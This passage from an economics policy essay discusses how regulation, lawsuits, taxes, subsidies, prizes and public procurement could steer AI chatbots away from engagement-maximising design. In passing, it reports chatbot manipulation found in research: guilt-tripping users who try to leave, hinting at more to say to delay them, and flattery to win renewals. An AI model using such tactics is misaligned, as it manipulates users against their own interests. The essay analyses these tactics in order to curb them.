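| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of age, disability or poverty, where significant harm is likely | Ban has applied since February 2025 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Planned consumer law on addictive design and manipulative interfaces | European Commission scheduled its proposal for late 2026; Parliament and member states must then agree |
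| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI and have a procedure for users who mention suicide; extra protection for minors | In force since January 2026 |
| Chinese draft rules on human-like AI services | Companies may not aim to make users dependent or to replace their social lives, and must let them leave easily | Regulator published the draft in December 2025 |

These rules act first on the harm. They may also make engagement less profitable, by removing some of the techniques that hold attention.

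The European ban on manipulative techniques applies only if the technique distorts someone's decision and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. A company that breaks it can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide revenue. A chatbot that steers travellers to a flight at nearly twice the price probably doesn't break the ban, because each traveller loses only a modest sum, but one that pushes a desperate borrower toward a predatory lender might. The authorities would still have to show that the chatbot had manipulated the borrower and not merely given bad advice, and the evidence would mostly be in the company's records.

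California's legislators considered regulating engagement directly. An early version of their bill would have required companies to take steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but the final law omits this. Among other things, the law requires companies to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. A teenager who talks to an AI companion for an hour every evening would never see that reminder. But people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which gives a company with many young users some reason to comply.

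The Chinese draft comes closest to regulating the techniques that researchers have tested. It would require an easy way to leave and forbid the service from keeping users who ask to stop. A regulator could check compliance by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' audit, which would mean simulating users who say goodbye and counting the replies that try to delay them. The regulator could easily prohibit making users feel guilty or demanding an answer. The most effective tactic in their experiment, hinting that the assistant has something more to say, would be harder to ban because sometimes the assistant does have something useful to add. Companies could switch to this tactic from the cruder ones.

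It is unclear whether such rules can redirect research. Acemoglu notes some evidence that energy standards, and not just energy prices, made room air conditioners more efficient. But an efficiency standard works because anyone can measure how much electricity a machine uses. Regulators have no comparable measure of manipulation, so a company can focus on meeting the wording of the rule instead of manipulating people less. A ban also doesn't determine what researchers work on next. They might move to useful work, or to a way of holding attention that the law doesn't cover.

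Lawsuits can address harmful designs that no legislator foresaw. Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI in January 2026, accusing it of endangering children, and other states have brought cases over chatbot harms. The threat of damages makes harmful designs less profitable. If a feature earns $10 million a year but carries a 5% annual chance of a $500 million judgment, its expected cost is $25 million a year and the company should drop it. This deterrent works for harms serious enough to bring to court, such as suicides and psychotic episodes. It does much less to stop a million people from each wasting twenty minutes a day, since none of them has lost enough to sue.

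### Paying for other inventions

A subsidy for useful work can produce the same technology ratio as a tax on engagement. A subsidy at rate $s$ has the same effect as a charge $t$ if

$$s=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A 10% charge corresponds to an 11% subsidy, and a 40% charge to a 67% subsidy. Businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic about $79 billion a year, by the conservative estimate used earlier. If a third of that were profit over the cost of serving them, a general 67% subsidy would cost almost $18 billion a year, and most of it would reward companies for building coding agents that they already have strong incentives to build.

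Funding makes more sense for useful AI that lacks eager buyers or takes years to show results. In *The Philosophy of AI* (2023), Acemoglu cites a tool that helps an electrician diagnose a rare fault by drawing on similar cases. He also mentions software that Taiwan has used to let citizens take part in government decisions.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2020), in *Steering Technological Progress*, work out when a government should try to influence invention at all. They are concerned with wages, not engagement. In their model, firms keep changing their technology until a further change adds nothing to output. A government that can't simply transfer money to poorer people can help them by taxing or subsidising technologies according to whom they benefit. The right tax on technology $k$ is

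$$\tau_k=-\sum_h \frac{\partial w_h}{\partial A_k}\,\mathbb{E}_i\!\left[\ell_{hi}\,(u'_i-\bar u')\right]-v_k$$

Here $\partial w_h/\partial A_k$ is how much the technology changes pay for work of type $h$, and $\ell_{hi}$ is how much of that work person $i$ does. The term $u'_i-\bar u'$ is positive for people to whom an extra dollar matters more than average, so a technology that raises their pay gets a subsidy. The last term, $v_k$, covers the technology's effect on the experience of work, such as how much meaning or companionship people find in it. Firms in the model ignore this effect because wages don't reflect it. One could add harm to chatbot users in the same way, although Korinek and Stiglitz don't.

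Their model of automation shows why a small correction can cost little. Suppose the market automates 40% of tasks and workers earn 60% of output.

| Tasks automated | Output | Workers' total income |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (market) | 100 | 60 |
| 30% | 98 | 69 |
| 20% | 91 | 73 |

The first step reduces output by about 2% and raises workers' income by 14%, because the last tasks that firms automated were barely worth automating. The second step reduces output further, with a smaller gain in workers' income. Similarly, if the market has gone somewhat too far toward engagement, moving a few researchers to other work should take away little that users value.

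Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in a later version of *Steering Technological Progress*, find that steering is worth more where the social safety net works badly. They also find that as labour loses economic value, policy should rely more on redistribution, and steering should aim more at human well-being than at productivity. If AI reduces the value of human work, chatbots' effect on how people spend their free time would become a larger part of the case for intervention.

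Research grants are the simplest way to steer AI development. Governments already fund a good deal of AI research, and the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* suggests requiring applicants to assess how their work would affect different kinds of workers. Funders could also ask about effects on users' time and independence. However, applicants can easily write persuasive assessments that are hard to check. Grants also seem to work better when officials don't specify the research too closely. Acemoglu cites a study in which American defence contracts that left the topic open produced more successful innovations than traditional contracts, and his own work with two colleagues found that top-down incentives in Chinese universities distorted research.

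A prize can pay for results that take too long to interest a company. The government might promise a tutoring company $200 for each pupil who is still ahead of a comparison group two years later. With 100,000 such pupils, the company would earn $20 million, so it would have a reason to care about more than how often children open the app. Korinek and Stiglitz similarly suggest that governments commit in advance to measures they will take once an innovation's effects are clear. This helps when inventors can predict the effects but officials can't. The company could still game the prize by recruiting pupils who would do well anyway, so the government would have to assign pupils at random. The company must also believe that a later government will pay.

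Governments can also buy the kind of AI they want developed. The best evidence that this works comes from the vaccine policies Finkelstein studied, where guaranteed demand led to many more clinical trials, though not to more basic research. In China, facial recognition firms that won police contracts with access to a lot of data went on to write more commercial software too. A school system buying AI tutors could prohibit advertising and ask for evidence that pupils learn. But the vendor might make a special version for schools and continue to train its consumer version for engagement. The contract would then fund some research on teaching without changing the consumer product.

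A public AI service would give people an alternative to commercial chatbots. Swiss universities released a free, open model called Apertus in 2025, and a service built on such a model could run without ads or the need to maximise return visits. But it would be hard to keep up with commercial models. If the public chatbot were a year behind, most people would probably use a commercial one despite the ads, and the public chatbot's developers would have little effect on what the large companies research.

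### Could a government do better than the market?

Some economists and writers think governments should support research in general and leave its direction alone. Acemoglu cites the science writer Matt Ridley, who argues that innovation suffers when governments try to steer it. Acemoglu accepts that officials could choose worse than the market. He responds that they can measure markups and harms, correct for those, and let companies decide what to invent, so they don't need to pick winning technologies.

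That answer is stronger for energy than for AI, where outsiders know neither the harm nor the margins. If a government misjudged the margins and imposed the 40% charge when useful work had the higher markup, as in the last row of the earlier worked example, engagement technology would end up at about a tenth of its best level relative to useful work. Society would lose good language games, companions for lonely people and tutors that children enjoy.

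A small charge limits this risk. If there were no distortion to correct, a 10% charge would push the technology ratio about 25% below its best level. Acemoglu estimated that a somewhat smaller distortion in automation cost about 1% of consumption. But a small tax on advertising revenue might achieve nothing, because in the platform model described earlier, a flat tax works only if it is high enough to make the company switch to subscriptions. Scientists can move gradually, but changing a business model is closer to all or nothing. A government that starts with a small tax may therefore see no effect and conclude, perhaps wrongly, that advertising doesn't matter.

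### Who would pay for free chatbots?

Advertising helps pay to serve people who would never buy a subscription. If a 50% tax made serving them unprofitable, OpenAI could offer fewer free messages or a weaker free model, which would hurt the poorest users most. This is the most serious drawback of taxing ads, but at present it would be fairly cheap to offset. At the earlier estimate of $4 a year for each user who sees ads, a government could replace all the ad revenue from 50 million people for $200 million a year. If chatbot ads became as lucrative as Meta's, at about $48 per daily user, replacing that revenue would cost $2.4 billion.

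Shoppers would probably pay part of the tax too, because advertisers facing higher ad prices would try to recover the cost from them. Maryland's legislators seem to have expected something like this, since their law barred companies from showing the tax to customers as a separate charge. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down that provision for violating free speech, AP reports. But higher ad prices also discourage advertising, which is what Acemoglu and Johnson want. If advertisers are mostly taking customers from one another, the economy loses little when they all advertise less.

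Acemoglu and Johnson favour subscriptions because revenue would then depend on the product's lasting quality. This is plausible for a coding assistant, but a companion app may also win renewals through flattery or emotional attachment. An advertising tax would not prevent this, and might encourage it by pushing more companies to compete for renewals. A tax on hours of use would cover subscription products too, but it would tax time with a good AI tutor as heavily as time with a flattering companion app.
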